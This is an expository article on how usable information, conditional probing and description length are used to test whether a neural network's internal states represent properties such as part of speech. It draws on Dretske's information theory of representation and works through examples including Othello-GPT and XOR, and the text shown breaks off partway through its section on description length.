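# Usable information and description length as tests for representation in neural networks

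## Why is correlation not enough for representation?

Usable information and description length both measure how easily an observer can recover a property of an input from the internal activity of an artificial neural network. Researchers apply them mostly to language models, which are networks that learn to predict text, hoping to support claims such as "this layer represents parts of speech". That claim is stronger than saying the layer's activity correlates with parts of speech. Computer scientists and philosophers still disagree about how much stronger it is and what evidence would justify it.

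A neural network turns an input into an output in stages called layers. A language model first splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns each one a vector (a list of numbers). Each layer then computes a new vector at every token's position from the previous layer's vectors. The vector at a given layer and position, for a given input, is an *internal state*. To study how these states relate to parts of speech, a researcher collects them for many words in context, labels each with the correct part of speech, and trains a separate classifier to predict the label from the state, without changing the network. The classifier is a *probe*, and what the labels record, here part of speech, is the *property*.

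A probe that beats guessing has found a correlation, but the network may still not represent what the probe predicts. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2024) discusses Othello-GPT, a language model that Li and colleagues trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. Probes on its internal states could predict whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or blank with an error rate of only 1.7%. Goldstein and Levinstein consider the possibility that the states merely preserve the list of moves. A powerful enough probe could then recover the moves, learn the rules of Othello during its own training, and compute the board. The probe would be just as accurate, even though the network had no representation of the board.

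### Entropy and mutual information

Information theory makes the worry exact. The *entropy* of a property is the average uncertainty about its label before anyone has looked at the state:

$$H(T) = -\sum_{t} p(t)\,\log_2 p(t)$$

Here $T$ is the property and $p(t)$ is the share of cases with label $t$. The unit is the bit. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, a fair die about 2.6. The *conditional entropy* $H(T \mid R)$ is the average uncertainty that remains once the state $R$ is known, and *mutual information* is the difference between the two:

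$$I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T \mid R)$$

The word "love" can be a noun or a verb. Suppose it occurs a hundred times in the input to a network whose state has only two possible values, A and B.

| | Noun | Verb |
|---|---|---|
| State A | 45 | 5 |
| State B | 5 | 45 |

Half the occurrences are nouns, so $H(T)$ is 1 bit. Among the fifty occurrences with state A, nine in ten are nouns, and the entropy of a nine-to-one split is about 0.47 bits. State B has the reverse split, so its entropy is the same. The mutual information is therefore 1 − 0.47, or about 0.53 bits.

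Now suppose the network gives each of the hundred occurrences its own state. The state then determines which occurrence it was, and therefore whether it was a noun or a verb, so the conditional entropy falls to zero and the mutual information rises to the full 1 bit. This would happen even if the hundred vectors were random, because mutual information depends on which inputs share a state, not on how the states are arranged.

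### Representing as carrying information

Philosophers tried to explain representation in terms of information long before anyone probed a language model. In Dretske's *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1983), a signal carries the information that something is F when the probability that it is F is 1 given the signal and what the receiver already knows, but less than 1 given that knowledge alone. A fuel gauge carries the information that there is petrol in the tank only if its reading makes this certain. Information in this sense exists objectively, whether or not anyone knows how to extract it.

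Dretske had reasons for demanding certainty, strict as that is. If a probability of 0.9 were enough, information could get lost in a chain of copies, because each link could have a probability of 0.91 while the whole chain fell below 0.9. He also could not find a lower threshold that was not arbitrary. Someone who draws a ball from a bag of 94 red and 6 white balls does not know from those proportions alone that the ball is red.

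Suppes, in *Probability and information*, thought the requirement of certainty a mistake, though not one fatal to the general plan. Later theorists dropped it. In the statistical theory that the psychologist Marius Usher put forward in *A Statistical Referential Theory of Content* (2001), a concept represents the class of objects most likely to have caused it, as mutual information measures this. Artiga and Sebastián, in *Informational Theories of Content and Mental Representation*, write the theory as two comparisons. State $R_i$ represents $S_i$ if, for every rival $j$,

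$$P(R_i \mid S_i) > P(R_i \mid S_j) \quad\text{and}\quad P(S_i \mid R_i) > P(S_i \mid R_j).$$

A pattern of brain activity represents dogs if dogs trigger it more reliably than wolves or fat cats do, and if it is a better sign of a dog than any other pattern, including one that responds to mammals in general. If a fat cat occasionally triggers the pattern, that is an error. Dretske's original condition did not allow for such errors, because on that condition a signal can carry the information that there is a dog only when there is one.

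Most people in this tradition, including Dretske, have still wanted more than statistics. A belief can be false, so Dretske added that a belief-like state must have acquired an information-carrying role during learning. A child who has learned the word "bird" and then applies it to an aeroplane is mistaken because the child is using an internal structure that developed to register birds. According to Stich (1990), in *Building Belief*, Dretske later required the state to have a function. For example, some internal state of a rat correlates with a light, and when conditioning makes that state a cause of pressing a bar, registering the light becomes the state's function. Stich doubted that this settles much. The same state also correlates with a closed switch and with the fact that pressing the bar will now produce food, so it is unclear which of these the state has the function of registering.

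Artiga and Sebastián's more basic objection is that the two comparisons might identify what a representation is about, but give no reason to call a state a representation in the first place, because everything carries information about its causes and effects. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point with two examples. Green leaves carry information about past sunlight, and a person's heart rate carries information about how excited they are, but few would say that leaves represent the sun in the sense that brains represent things. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) therefore reserves the word "representation" for components whose function is to encode information about something external and so to drive appropriate behaviour. It also reports that Harding has turned philosophical conditions of this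 kind into criteria for testing networks.

Usher (2004), in *Comment on Ryder's SINBAD Neurosemantics*, disagrees, arguing that functions are unnecessary because misrepresentation is a normal result of noisy categorisation. Usher cites neurons in monkeys that responded to cats during one task and to animals with long legs after the experimenters changed the task. What those neurons represent seems to depend on their present statistics, regardless of their history. Even so, the statistical theory counts only the strongest correlation as a representation, and no one else in this debate who wants representation to explain behaviour counts every correlation as one either.

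### Why every sentence-level property is in the states

In a neural network, information turns out to be even cheaper than the leaves suggest. The argument needs one standard result, the *data-processing inequality*. For any function $c$,

$$I(T;R) \ge I(T;c(R)).$$

Computing a function of $R$ can lose information about $T$ but can never add any. In the "love" example, merging states A and B would reduce the mutual information from 0.53 bits to zero, and no function of A and B could raise it above 0.53 bits.

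Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, applied the inequality to BERT, a language model that assigns each word a vector depending on the whole sentence around it. Let $S$ be the sentence, $T$ a syntactic property such as part of speech, and $\mathrm{BERT}(S)$ the resulting sequence of internal states. Assume that distinct sentences always produce distinct states. Then there is an inverse function, $\mathrm{BERT}^{-1}$, that leads from the states back to the sentence, and the proof takes one line:

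$$I(T;S) \ge I(T;\mathrm{BERT}(S)) \ge I(T;\mathrm{BERT}^{-1}(\mathrm{BERT}(S))) = I(T;S)$$

Computing the states from the sentence cannot add information about syntax, and neither can recovering the sentence from the states. Since we end with the same sentence we started with, neither step can have lost any either. The states therefore carry exactly as much information about syntax as the sentence does.

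The assumption that different sentences get different vectors is mild. There are only countably many sentences and uncountably many vectors, so an exact coincidence is very unlikely if we ignore the finite precision of real computers, as Pimentel and colleagues do. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proved that in standard decoder-only transformers with smooth components, the main current design, different prompts produce different final-token states with probability one, both at random initialisation and after any finite amount of training. The paper also found no coincidence in about five billion pairs of prompts. Coarse rounding can break the result, and *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025) found a modest number of collisions when states were rounded to 4 bits but none at 8 bits.

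The one-line proof does not depend on what the network has learned. It applies to an untrained network with random weights as well as a trained one, and to any layer at which the states stay distinct. All such layers and networks therefore have the same mutual information with part of speech. The states also fully determine any property that the sentence determines, such as whether its third word has an odd number of letters, so they meet even Dretske's requirement of certainty. This is why Pimentel and colleagues concluded that a perfect probe would yield insights about language but none about the network.

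According to Dretske, a system must discard information to recognise something. A computer that recognises the letter A has to ignore the letter's size and orientation, and one that passed along everything it received would recognise nothing. An internal state that still identifies the entire prompt has discarded nothing. If a network with such states distinguishes nouns from verbs, the evidence has to lie in how the states arrange the information or in how later layers use it.

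Intervening on a network's states, instead of only decoding them, helps, but intervention also needs a restriction. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) studied a method that looks for an algorithm's variables inside a network by swapping pieces of internal states and checking whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. They proved, under fairly weak assumptions, that any network matches any algorithm if the researcher may use arbitrarily complex functions to locate the pieces. In their experiments on a simple language task, the method found a perfect match even in models whose weights were still random.

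Real probes vary in their success from layer to layer and from network to network. This is consistent with the theorem, because a real probe does not measure mutual information. Its errors give only a lower bound, so Pimentel and colleagues argue that one should always choose the most accurate probe available. Their own measurements show how far such a bound can be from the true value. They compared how much information BERT's states and fastText vectors, which ignore context, provide about part of speech in eleven languages. In theory BERT cannot do worse, because its states determine the word and the word determines its fastText vector. But in six of the eleven languages, the estimate for BERT was slightly lower. For Turkish, a deep probe was left with 0.36 bits of uncertainty given BERT's states and 0.23 given the fastText vectors. Pimentel and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty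 of learning the right function from a finite training set, which means their estimates reflected how hard the information was to extract. They ended by urging the field to define *ease of extraction* properly.

### Three restrictions and four tests

Researchers have proposed three ways of doing so. The first is to choose a *decoder class*, such as all linear classifiers, and count only the reduction in uncertainty that its best member achieves. This is usable information. The second is to count the bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the states, including the bits needed to describe the decoder. This total is the description length, and it is short when the property is easy to extract. The third is to test the probe on a *control task* as well, in which every word type has a randomly assigned label, and count only the margin by which it does better on the real labels.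 In the Othello story, a linear probe could not play through a game, and a decoder with the rules built in would take many bits to describe. A probe powerful enough to reconstruct the board might also do suspiciously well on random labels.

Each proposal yields a number that can differ between a trained and an untrained network, whereas mutual information is the same for both if every input produces a distinct state. A further question is whether that number distinguishes representation from mere correlation in a principled way, and one can reasonably ask four things of such a distinction.

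A test for representation should classify the clear cases correctly. Suppose a network is built by hand so that one component of its state stores whether the subject of a sentence is plural, and later layers compute the verb's ending from that component. If anything in a network represents grammatical number, that component does. The test should not count a random network as representing number merely because its states happen to preserve the sentence.

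The line between representation and mere correlation should also relate to what the network does. Baker and colleagues describe a rat looking for food in a maze. Details of the wall's texture may be linearly decodable from its brain activity (a linear classifier could predict them) yet make no difference to where the rat goes. They also describe a person wearing prism glasses that flip the image, who reaches left for an object on the right. That person's visual system carries as much information about the object as anyone else's, so we can call its state a misrepresentation only by considering what the person goes on to do.

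A test for representation should give the same result when a network's internal states are recoded in a way that doesn't affect what the network does. For example, an engineer can multiply every internal state at some layer by an invertible matrix and build the inverse into the weights that read it, which leaves the outputs exactly the same. Mutual information meets this requirement but is too permissive, because it also stays the same under scramblings that the *downstream system*, the part of the network that receives the state and computes the output from it, could never undo. In the standard example, the output of the retina contains information about which object a person is looking at, as Baker and colleagues note, but the brain has to process the signal further before a linear decoder could identify the object.

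Finally, facts about the system should determine whether a state represents something. Mutual information does well here because the network and the distribution of inputs fix its value, much as Dretske wanted. Restricting the decoder could make the answer depend on the researcher too. If a researcher uses only linear probes out of habit, then the claim that "the state represents part of speech" is partly about the researcher. Some choice is probably unavoidable, since somebody has to decide which inputs to study, and Dretske accepted a pragmatic element in deciding which background conditions to treat as stable. But the choice of decoder should have a better justification than convenience.

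A measure could pass some of these tests and still support only a modest conclusion. Ease of extraction might be necessary for representation but not sufficient, so that its absence would count against a representation and its presence would prove little. Or it might be sufficient but not necessary, since the network might hold the property in a form that the probe could not read. Representation might also come in degrees. All three proposals produce numbers on a continuous scale, and anyone who wants to set a threshold on that scale faces Dretske's problem with the bag of balls again. Herrmann and Levinstein, whose work Williams and colleagues discuss, take a graded view of belief in language models, on which it is more useful to treat an internal state as belief-like the more fully it meets their requirements.

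## What is usable information, and how is it measured?

Mutual information puts no limit on the decoder's computing power. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, developed usable information as a measure that does. Their motivating example is an intercepted encrypted message. An eavesdropper with unlimited computing power could decrypt it, so the encrypted text has as much mutual information with the sender's plans as the plain text. But the encrypted text is useless to an eavesdropper who cannot break the cipher, and usable information is meant to reflect that.

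### The definition

A decoder $f$ takes a state $r$ and assigns a probability $f[r](t)$ to each label $t$. If $t$ is the correct label, the decoder's *log loss* is $-\log_2 f[r](t)$. The loss is zero when the decoder gave $t$ a probability of 1, 1 bit when it gave 1/2, and 2 bits when it gave 1/4, and it grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. A decoder must also be able to answer without a state, when its input is a null symbol, $\varnothing$. The best it can do then is match the overall frequencies of the labels.

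Xu and colleagues call the decoder class $\mathcal{V}$ a *predictive family*. Two quantities follow from it:

$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(T) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\big[-\log_2 f[\varnothing](T)\big] \qquad H_{\mathcal{V}}(T \mid R) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\big[-\log_2 f[R](T)\big]$$

$T$ is the property and $R$ the state, as before. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over inputs, and $\inf$ for the lowest value that members of the class can reach or come arbitrarily close to. So $H_{\mathcal{V}}(T)$, the *V-entropy*, is the lowest average loss without the state, and $H_{\mathcal{V}}(T \mid R)$ is the lowest average loss with it. Usable information, or *V-information*, is the difference:

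$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(R \to T) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(T) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(T \mid R)$$

If some decoder in a class can output a distribution $P$, the class must also contain a decoder that outputs $P$ for every state and for $\varnothing$. Xu and colleagues call this condition *optional ignorance* because the observer can always disregard the state. Linear probes satisfy it because setting all the weights to zero leaves only the constant term.

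Without this condition, the measured information can be too low or too high. Suppose half the labels are "noun", half are "verb", and the state is unrelated to them. If every decoder in the class had to give one of the two labels a probability of 0.9 when it received a state, but could give each label 0.5 without one, the average loss would be 1 bit without the state and about 1.74 bits with it, so the state would appear to carry −0.74 bits. Now suppose nine labels in ten are "noun", the state is still irrelevant, and the decoders can express those odds only when they receive a state and must otherwise give each label 0.5. The state would then appear to carry 0.53 bits.

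### Special cases and properties

When $\mathcal{V}$ contains every function, usable information is mutual information. The proof splits the average loss of a decoder into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[-\log_2 f[R](T)\big] = H(T \mid R) + \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot \mid R)\,\|\,f[R]\big)\big]$$

Here $p(\cdot \mid R)$ is the true distribution of labels given the state, and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the decoder's output is from it. The divergence is zero only when the two agree. An unrestricted class contains the decoder that always outputs the true distribution, so the divergence is zero and only Shannon's conditional entropy remains. A restricted class may lack that decoder, in which case the restriction adds the smallest divergence the class can achieve, in bits.

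Another choice of class yields a statistic that many probing papers report anyway. Suppose the property is a number, such as a word's depth in the sentence's syntax tree. Let each decoder answer with a Gaussian distribution whose variance is fixed at 1/2 and whose mean is a linear function of the state. Log loss, now with natural logarithms, becomes squared error plus a constant, the constants cancel, and

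$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(R \to T) = R^2 \cdot \mathrm{Var}(T)$$

where $R^2$ (no relation to the state $R$) is the share of variance that linear regression explains. The factor $\mathrm{Var}(T)$ has an awkward consequence. Because the class fixes the decoder's variance, measuring the same quantity in centimetres instead of metres multiplies its usable information by ten thousand. For numerical properties it is usually safer to compare $R^2$ itself.

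Enlarging the class of decoders never raises either entropy, since the old decoders remain available. Usable information is the difference between the two entropies, so it can still fall if $H_{\mathcal{V}}(T)$ drops more than $H_{\mathcal{V}}(T \mid R)$. For the usual classification probes, however, it never falls. Such a probe ends in a softmax, a function that turns scores into probabilities, and its constant term lets it match the label frequencies exactly. $H_{\mathcal{V}}(T)$ therefore equals the ordinary entropy $H(T)$ for every class of these probes, and a larger class can reduce only $H_{\mathcal{V}}(T \mid R)$. For the same reason, usable information never exceeds mutual information for these probes.

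Optional ignorance ensures that usable information, like mutual information, is never negative and is zero whenever the state and the property are independent. Unlike mutual information, it has a direction, which is why its notation has an arrow. For example, multiplying two large primes is easy, but recovering them from the product is, as far as anyone knows, hard. If only fast algorithms are allowed, the primes therefore carry far more usable information about the product than the product does about the primes.

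For neural networks, the most important difference is that computation can create usable information. Let $R$ be the encrypted message, $c$ the decryption algorithm, $T$ the topic, and $\mathcal{V}$ a class of decoders able to read ordinary prose. Decryption adds no mutual information with the topic, but

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(c(R) \to T) > I_{\mathcal{V}}(R \to T) \approx 0.$$

A layer can do for a linear probe what decryption does for a reader, and bring part of speech within the probe's reach.

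Xu and colleagues tested this on short videos of two digits moving around. In one version the movement was deterministic, so every pair of frames had the same mutual information and, as with a language model's layers, only the difficulty of extracting it varied. An algorithm using mutual information could not have put these frames in order. Xu and colleagues used a neural network that predicts images as their class. Usable information tended to fall, though irregularly, as frames grew further apart, and it was enough to recover the order of frames fewer than nine steps apart.

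The Shannon entropy of a pair of variables equals the entropy of one plus the conditional entropy of the other. This chain rule does not hold in general for V-entropy, so the usable information in the parts of a state may not add up to the usable information in the whole.

### A worked example

The smallest case where mutual and usable information differ has a state of two independent fair bits, $a$ and $b$. The property is their exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of them is 1.

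| $a$ | $b$ | $T = a$ XOR $b$ | $ab$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Each row has probability 1/4. The property is 1 half the time, so $H(T)$ is 1 bit. The state determines the property completely, so the mutual information is also 1 bit.

A linear probe computes a score $z = w_1 a + w_2 b + k$ and outputs $1/(1+e^{-z})$ as the probability that $T = 1$. Write $z_{00}$, $z_{01}$, $z_{10}$ and $z_{11}$ for its scores in the four rows. Because the score is linear,

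$$z_{00} + z_{11} = z_{01} + z_{10}.$$

Let $\ell(z) = \log_2(1 + e^{z})$. The log loss is $\ell(z)$ in the rows where $T = 0$ and $\ell(-z)$ in the rows where $T = 1$. Since $\ell$ curves upwards, the average of its values is at least its value at the average (Jensen's inequality):

$$\tfrac14\big[\ell(z_{00}) + \ell(z_{11}) + \ell(-z_{01}) + \ell(-z_{10})\big] \;\ge\; \ell\!\left(\frac{z_{00} + z_{11} - z_{01} - z_{10}}{4}\right) = \ell(0) = 1$$

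No linear probe can have an average loss below 1 bit, the loss it would get by ignoring the state, so the linear usable information is exactly zero.

A linear classifier that answers 1 whenever $a + b$ exceeds 1/2 is still right in three rows out of four. In the remaining row, its score is on the wrong side of the threshold and three times as far from it as in the other rows. Compared with giving both answers equal probability, that one confident error increases the total log loss by at least as much as the three correct answers reduce it. A linear probe can therefore have above-chance accuracy even when the usable information is zero.

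Now add a third coordinate to the state, the product $ab$. XOR has become a linear function of the state, because

$$T = a + b - 2ab.$$

A probe with the score $z = m(2a + 2b - 4ab - 1)$ outputs $+m$ when $T = 1$ and $-m$ when $T = 0$. Its loss in every row is $\log_2(1 + e^{-m})$, which is below 0.0001 bits at $m = 10$ and approaches zero as $m$ grows. Linear usable information is now 1 bit. The mutual information is still 1 bit, because $a$ and $b$ already determine $ab$.

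A neural network can make this change with a single rectified linear unit, a common type of unit that outputs its input when that is positive and zero otherwise. Given $a + b - 1$, it outputs $ab$. If the unit belongs to the network, a linear probe on the next layer extracts 1 bit. If it belongs to the probe, a probe from a slightly larger decoder class extracts 1 bit from the original state. The computation is the same in both cases, so whether the original state has 0 bits or 1 bit of usable information depends on where the researcher draws the boundary between network and probe.

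### Estimating it from a sample

Researchers estimate V-information by training two decoders, one on the states and the other on a constant input, so that the second learns only the label frequencies. The estimate is the second decoder's average loss on new inputs minus the first's. Using the training inputs instead could overstate the information. Suppose each of the hundred occurrences of "love" has a random vector of 768 numbers as its state. Because there are more dimensions than points, a linear probe can separate the nouns from the verbs perfectly, and the estimate on this sample would be a full bit. The true value is zero, because the next occurrence's random vector will be unrelated to its label.

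Xu and colleagues proved a limit on this kind of error. Let $\hat I_{\mathcal{V}}$ be the usable information computed on a sample of $N$ labelled states, and assume that every log-probability lies between $-B$ and $B$. Then, with a probability of at least $1 - 2\delta$,

$$\big|\,I_{\mathcal{V}} - \hat I_{\mathcal{V}}\,\big| \;\le\; 4\,\mathfrak{R}_N(\mathcal{G}_{\mathcal{V}}) + 2B\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(1/\delta)}{N}}$$

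Both sides are in nats, the unit for natural logarithms; one nat is about 1.44 bits. $\mathcal{G}_{\mathcal{V}}$ is the set of log-probability functions that the decoders produce. $\mathfrak{R}_N$ is its *Rademacher complexity*, which measures how well the class can fit noise. To calculate it, we attach a random plus or minus sign to each item in the sample, find the decoder whose log-probabilities best match the signs, and average the quality of that match over many draws. For simple classes it shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{N}$, so four times as much data roughly halves the bound.

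The guarantee is loose. With a sample of 10,000, 95 per cent confidence and no probability below about 0.7 per cent ($B = 5$), the last term alone is 0.27 nats, or 0.39 bits. Differences between layers are often a tenth of that. The theorem shows that the estimate converges to the right value and how fast, but in most probing papers the evidence for a small difference has to come from held-out data and repeated runs.

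Mutual information has no comparable guarantee. Its class contains every function, so when all the states in a sample are distinct, some function will match any pattern of signs, and the complexity term doesn't shrink as the sample grows. High-dimensional states almost never repeat, so we can't tell from an unrestricted decoder's fit whether it reflects a real dependence or memorisation.

Practical estimators of mutual information avoid this by making other assumptions, and Xu and colleagues review the problems with two of them. A CPC estimate cannot exceed the logarithm of the number of examples compared at once, so a batch of 1,024 limits it to 10 bits. An NWJ estimate has a variance of at least $(e^{I} - 1)/N$ even when its internal function is optimal, where $I$ is the true mutual information in nats and $N$ is the number of samples. At 20 nats, reducing the variance to 1 would take at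 least 485 million samples. Memorisation is a problem for both images and grammar, but these limits matter more for images, since a scheme with 17 parts of speech has an entropy of at most 4.1 bits.

V-information also assumes that training finds the best decoder in the class. This is reasonable for a linear probe, because its log loss has no suboptimal local minima. Nobody can guarantee it for large networks, as Frey and Ethayarajh acknowledge in *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026), which applies the measure to online shop listings.

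### Information about a single case

An average over a whole dataset gives no indication of which inputs are easy. Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2021), in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, therefore defined a version for individual cases, *pointwise V-information*. Let $g$ be the best decoder without the state and $g'$ the best decoder with it. For a state $r$ whose correct label is $t$,

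$$\mathrm{PVI}(r \to t) = -\log_2 g[\varnothing](t) + \log_2 g'[r](t).$$

This value is positive when the decoder gives the correct label a higher probability with the state than without it, and negative when it gives a lower one. In the original "love" table, the best decoder without the state gives each label a probability of 0.5. With the state, it gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 in ninety cases, each worth +0.85 bits, and 0.1 in the other ten, each worth −2.32 bits. The average is 0.53 bits, which is the figure for the whole table. Some cases can be negative because the same decoding rule applies to every case, but the average is never below zero because the best decoder can ignore the state if using it would lose more bits than it gained.

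Ethayarajh and colleagues used the measure on datasets, with text as the input and fine-tuned language models such as BERT as the class. One dataset, CoLA, labels sentences as grammatical or not. The lowest score they list for CoLA is −4.6 bits, for "Wash you!", which is labelled ungrammatical. BERT gave that label about a twenty-fourth of the probability that label frequencies alone would give it. "Cynthia chewed.", also labelled ungrammatical, scored −3.5. Some of the lowest-scoring sentences turned out to be mislabelled, so a strongly negative score may be a sign of a wrong label rather than a problem with the model.

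The scores depend on the dataset and the model as well as the individual case. The review "That was great!" could have different scores in a set of restaurant reviews and a set of film reviews, because the best decoders differ. How much the model matters varies with the task. The correlation between different models' scores was above 0.80 on SNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, but between 0.40 and 0.65 on CoLA. Anyone claiming that a network represents a property on a particular input should expect the same instability, especially where usable information is scarce.

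### What a state adds to a baseline

A word's identity usually reveals its part of speech, so most probing papers compare each layer with a baseline. The baseline is often layer 0, where each token's vector does not yet depend on the rest of the sentence. The traditional method is to probe both and subtract the baseline's score from the layer's. *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) pointed out a flaw in this method. A state that encodes part of speech only for ambiguous words like "love" would do worse than the baseline, because such words are fairly rare. The subtraction would then give a negative result, even though the state contains exactly the information the baseline lacks.

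Their remedy is to give the baseline to both probes. One receives the baseline vector $B$ joined to the state $R$, and the other receives $B$ joined to a vector of zeros. The difference in their losses estimates *conditional V-information*:

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(R \to T \mid B) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(T \mid B) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(T \mid B, R)$$

Omitting information that the baseline supplies no longer lowers the state's score, and repeating it doesn't raise the score. The definition requires a stronger form of optional ignorance, in which a decoder can ignore any one of its inputs while using the others. A probe whose first layer is frozen at random weights would not meet this requirement, because that layer mixes the inputs before any trainable layer can separate them.

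Hewitt and colleagues applied linear probes to RoBERTa, a language model similar to BERT with twelve layers above the word vectors. These are the figures for coarse part of speech, in bits beyond layer 0, calculated from the losses they report:

| Layer | Subtracting the baseline | Conditioning on the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.191 | 0.194 |
| 4 | 0.219 | 0.226 |
| 8 | 0.207 | 0.227 |
| 11 | 0.182 | 0.224 |
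| 12 | 0.175 | 0.219 |

Measured by subtraction, the gain in usable information about part of speech peaks around layer 4 and has fallen by a fifth at layer 12, but measured by conditioning, it hardly declines. The upper layers lose information that word identity would have supplied anyway, while the information derived from context remains linearly decodable almost to the end. In ELMo, an older model with two layers above its word vectors, conditioning shrank the gap between those two layers from 0.04 bits to 0.02. Conditioning did not change the pattern across layers for sentiment or for the names of people and places.

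This improves what a probe can show, because earlier papers had taken the decline as evidence about where a network handles syntax. The result is still about linear probes. Hewitt and colleagues treat $\mathcal{V}$ as a hypothesis about the form in which a network encodes a property, and deliberately do not say which class is correct.

### What the definition leaves open

The choice of class also affects comparisons between networks. In *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, Almudévar and Ortega (2026) measured the similarity of two layers by how well a function in $\mathcal{V}$ can predict each layer's states from the other's, taking the worse of the two directions. Across 12,459 comparisons between layers of 58 image-recognition networks, every pair scored as most similar when $\mathcal{V}$ contained all affine maps (linear maps plus a constant), less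 similar when it contained only rotations with a change of scale, and least similar with rotations alone. Centred kernel alignment, a popular similarity measure that seems to involve no decoder, closely tracked the score for rotations with scaling ($R^2 = 0.937$) in the simpler networks where they tested it. They suggest that such measures have a decoder class built in.

A class containing only rotations violates the theory's requirement of optional ignorance, because a rotation cannot ignore its input. Two unrelated layers of equal variance would then score −1 instead of 0. But the broader result does not depend on that class. Almudévar and Ortega conclude that no measure of similarity is universal and that users must choose $\mathcal{V}$ to suit their purpose, which they regard as a freedom rather than a defect. Someone who hopes that facts about the network will settle what it represents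 has more reason to object.

Xu and colleagues' fairness experiments show that the same features can contain little usable information for one class of predictors and much more for another. They trained features to conceal a sensitive attribute, such as a person's gender, from one class, then tried to recover the attribute with a different class. In one case a small neural network still achieved an AUC of 0.857, meaning that it would rank a random person with the attribute above a random person without it about 86 per cent of the time.

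Even with the class settled, no set number of bits marks the point at which a state begins to represent a property. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) argues that a raw probe score has no fixed meaning and proposes comparing it with a floor and a ceiling. The floor is what a simple description of the input already predicts, and the ceiling is what the full input could predict. The score is then judged by how much of the gap between them the probe recovers. Garg trained small networks to combine the results of simulated studies, then changed the simulation so that the data contained less information about how much the studies truly differed. For one target, a linear probe's conditional gain in $R^2$ fell from 0.58 to 0.31, while the largest available gain fell from 0.62 to 0.33. The probe still recovered about 95 per cent of the available gain, so its lower score was not evidence that the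 network's representation had deteriorated.

The same method changes how the Othello-GPT results should be interpreted. A description that records who placed each disc, but not which discs were later flipped, predicts whether a square is black, white or empty with an accuracy of 0.80. The published linear probe reached only 0.74, below this floor. When squares are labeled "mine", "theirs" or "empty" from the point of view of the player to move, a linear probe reaches 0.99 against a floor of 0.81, which is much better evidence that the network tracks the flips. Garg's scale makes such results comparable, but a researcher still has to choose the floor and decide how much of the gap above it a probe must recover. On the black, white and empty labels, a nonlinear probe recovers 45 per cent of the gap, and neither Garg's method nor the theory of usable information determines whether a state with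 that score represents the board.

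## What does description length add to a probe's accuracy?

Usable information depends on how well the best decoder in a class performs, but not on how hard that decoder is to specify or learn. A probe that has memorised a label for every word in its training text can have the same log loss as one that applies a short rule. Description length distinguishes the two because it counts the bits needed to describe the decoder as well as the bits needed to correct its errors.

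The idea comes from the minimum description length principle, which Jorma Rissanen introduced in 1978. *Minimum Description Length Revisited* (Grünwald and Roos, 2019) summarises it as the view that the shortest description of a set of data is the best explanation of it. A pattern belongs in the description only if stating it takes fewer bits than it saves. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) applies this to probing by imagining two people, Alice and Bob. Alice has a list of internal states and the correct label for each one. Bob has only the states, and Alice wants to send him the labels in as few bits as possible. The transmission is hypothetical, and researchers only need to calculate how many bits it would take.

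### What the labels cost

Suppose at first that Alice and Bob already share a trained probe. A code gives every possible message $m$ its own string of bits. If no string is the beginning of another, Bob always knows where a message ends, and the lengths $\ell(m)$ satisfy Kraft's inequality, $\sum_m 2^{-\ell(m)} \le 1$. The converse also holds: for any lengths that satisfy the inequality, such a code exists. Alice can therefore take any probability distribution $q$ over messages and give each message a string of $-\log_2 q(m)$ bits, rounded up, because

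$$\sum_m 2^{-\lceil -\log_2 q(m) \rceil} \le \sum_m q(m) = 1.$$

Four messages with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, for example, could have the strings 0, 10, 110 and 111.

Now treat the whole list of $n$ labels as one message. The probability that the probe $f$ gives to the list is the product of the probabilities it gives to the individual labels, so the length of the message, to within one bit, is

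$$L_f = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log_2 f[r_i](t_i).$$

This is the probe's total log loss. For the best decoder in a class $\mathcal{V}$ and a long list, it is about $n \cdot H_{\mathcal{V}}(T \mid R)$, so description length has added nothing yet. Without a probe, Alice could send each label in $\log_2 K$ bits, where $K$ is the number of possible labels.

But Bob does not have the probe, so a fair total must include the bits Alice needs to send it. Otherwise, she could choose a probe that listed the right label for every state, and the labels would add no bits to the total.

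### Two ways of paying for the probe

The most direct method is a *two-part code*, in which Alice sends the probe's weights and then the labels. For ordinary neural probes, the weights alone take far more bits than sending the labels without a probe. The probe in Voita and Titov's main experiment has about two million weights, which would take 66 million bits at 32 bits each. Sending all 950,028 training labels at the flat rate takes about 5.2 million bits.

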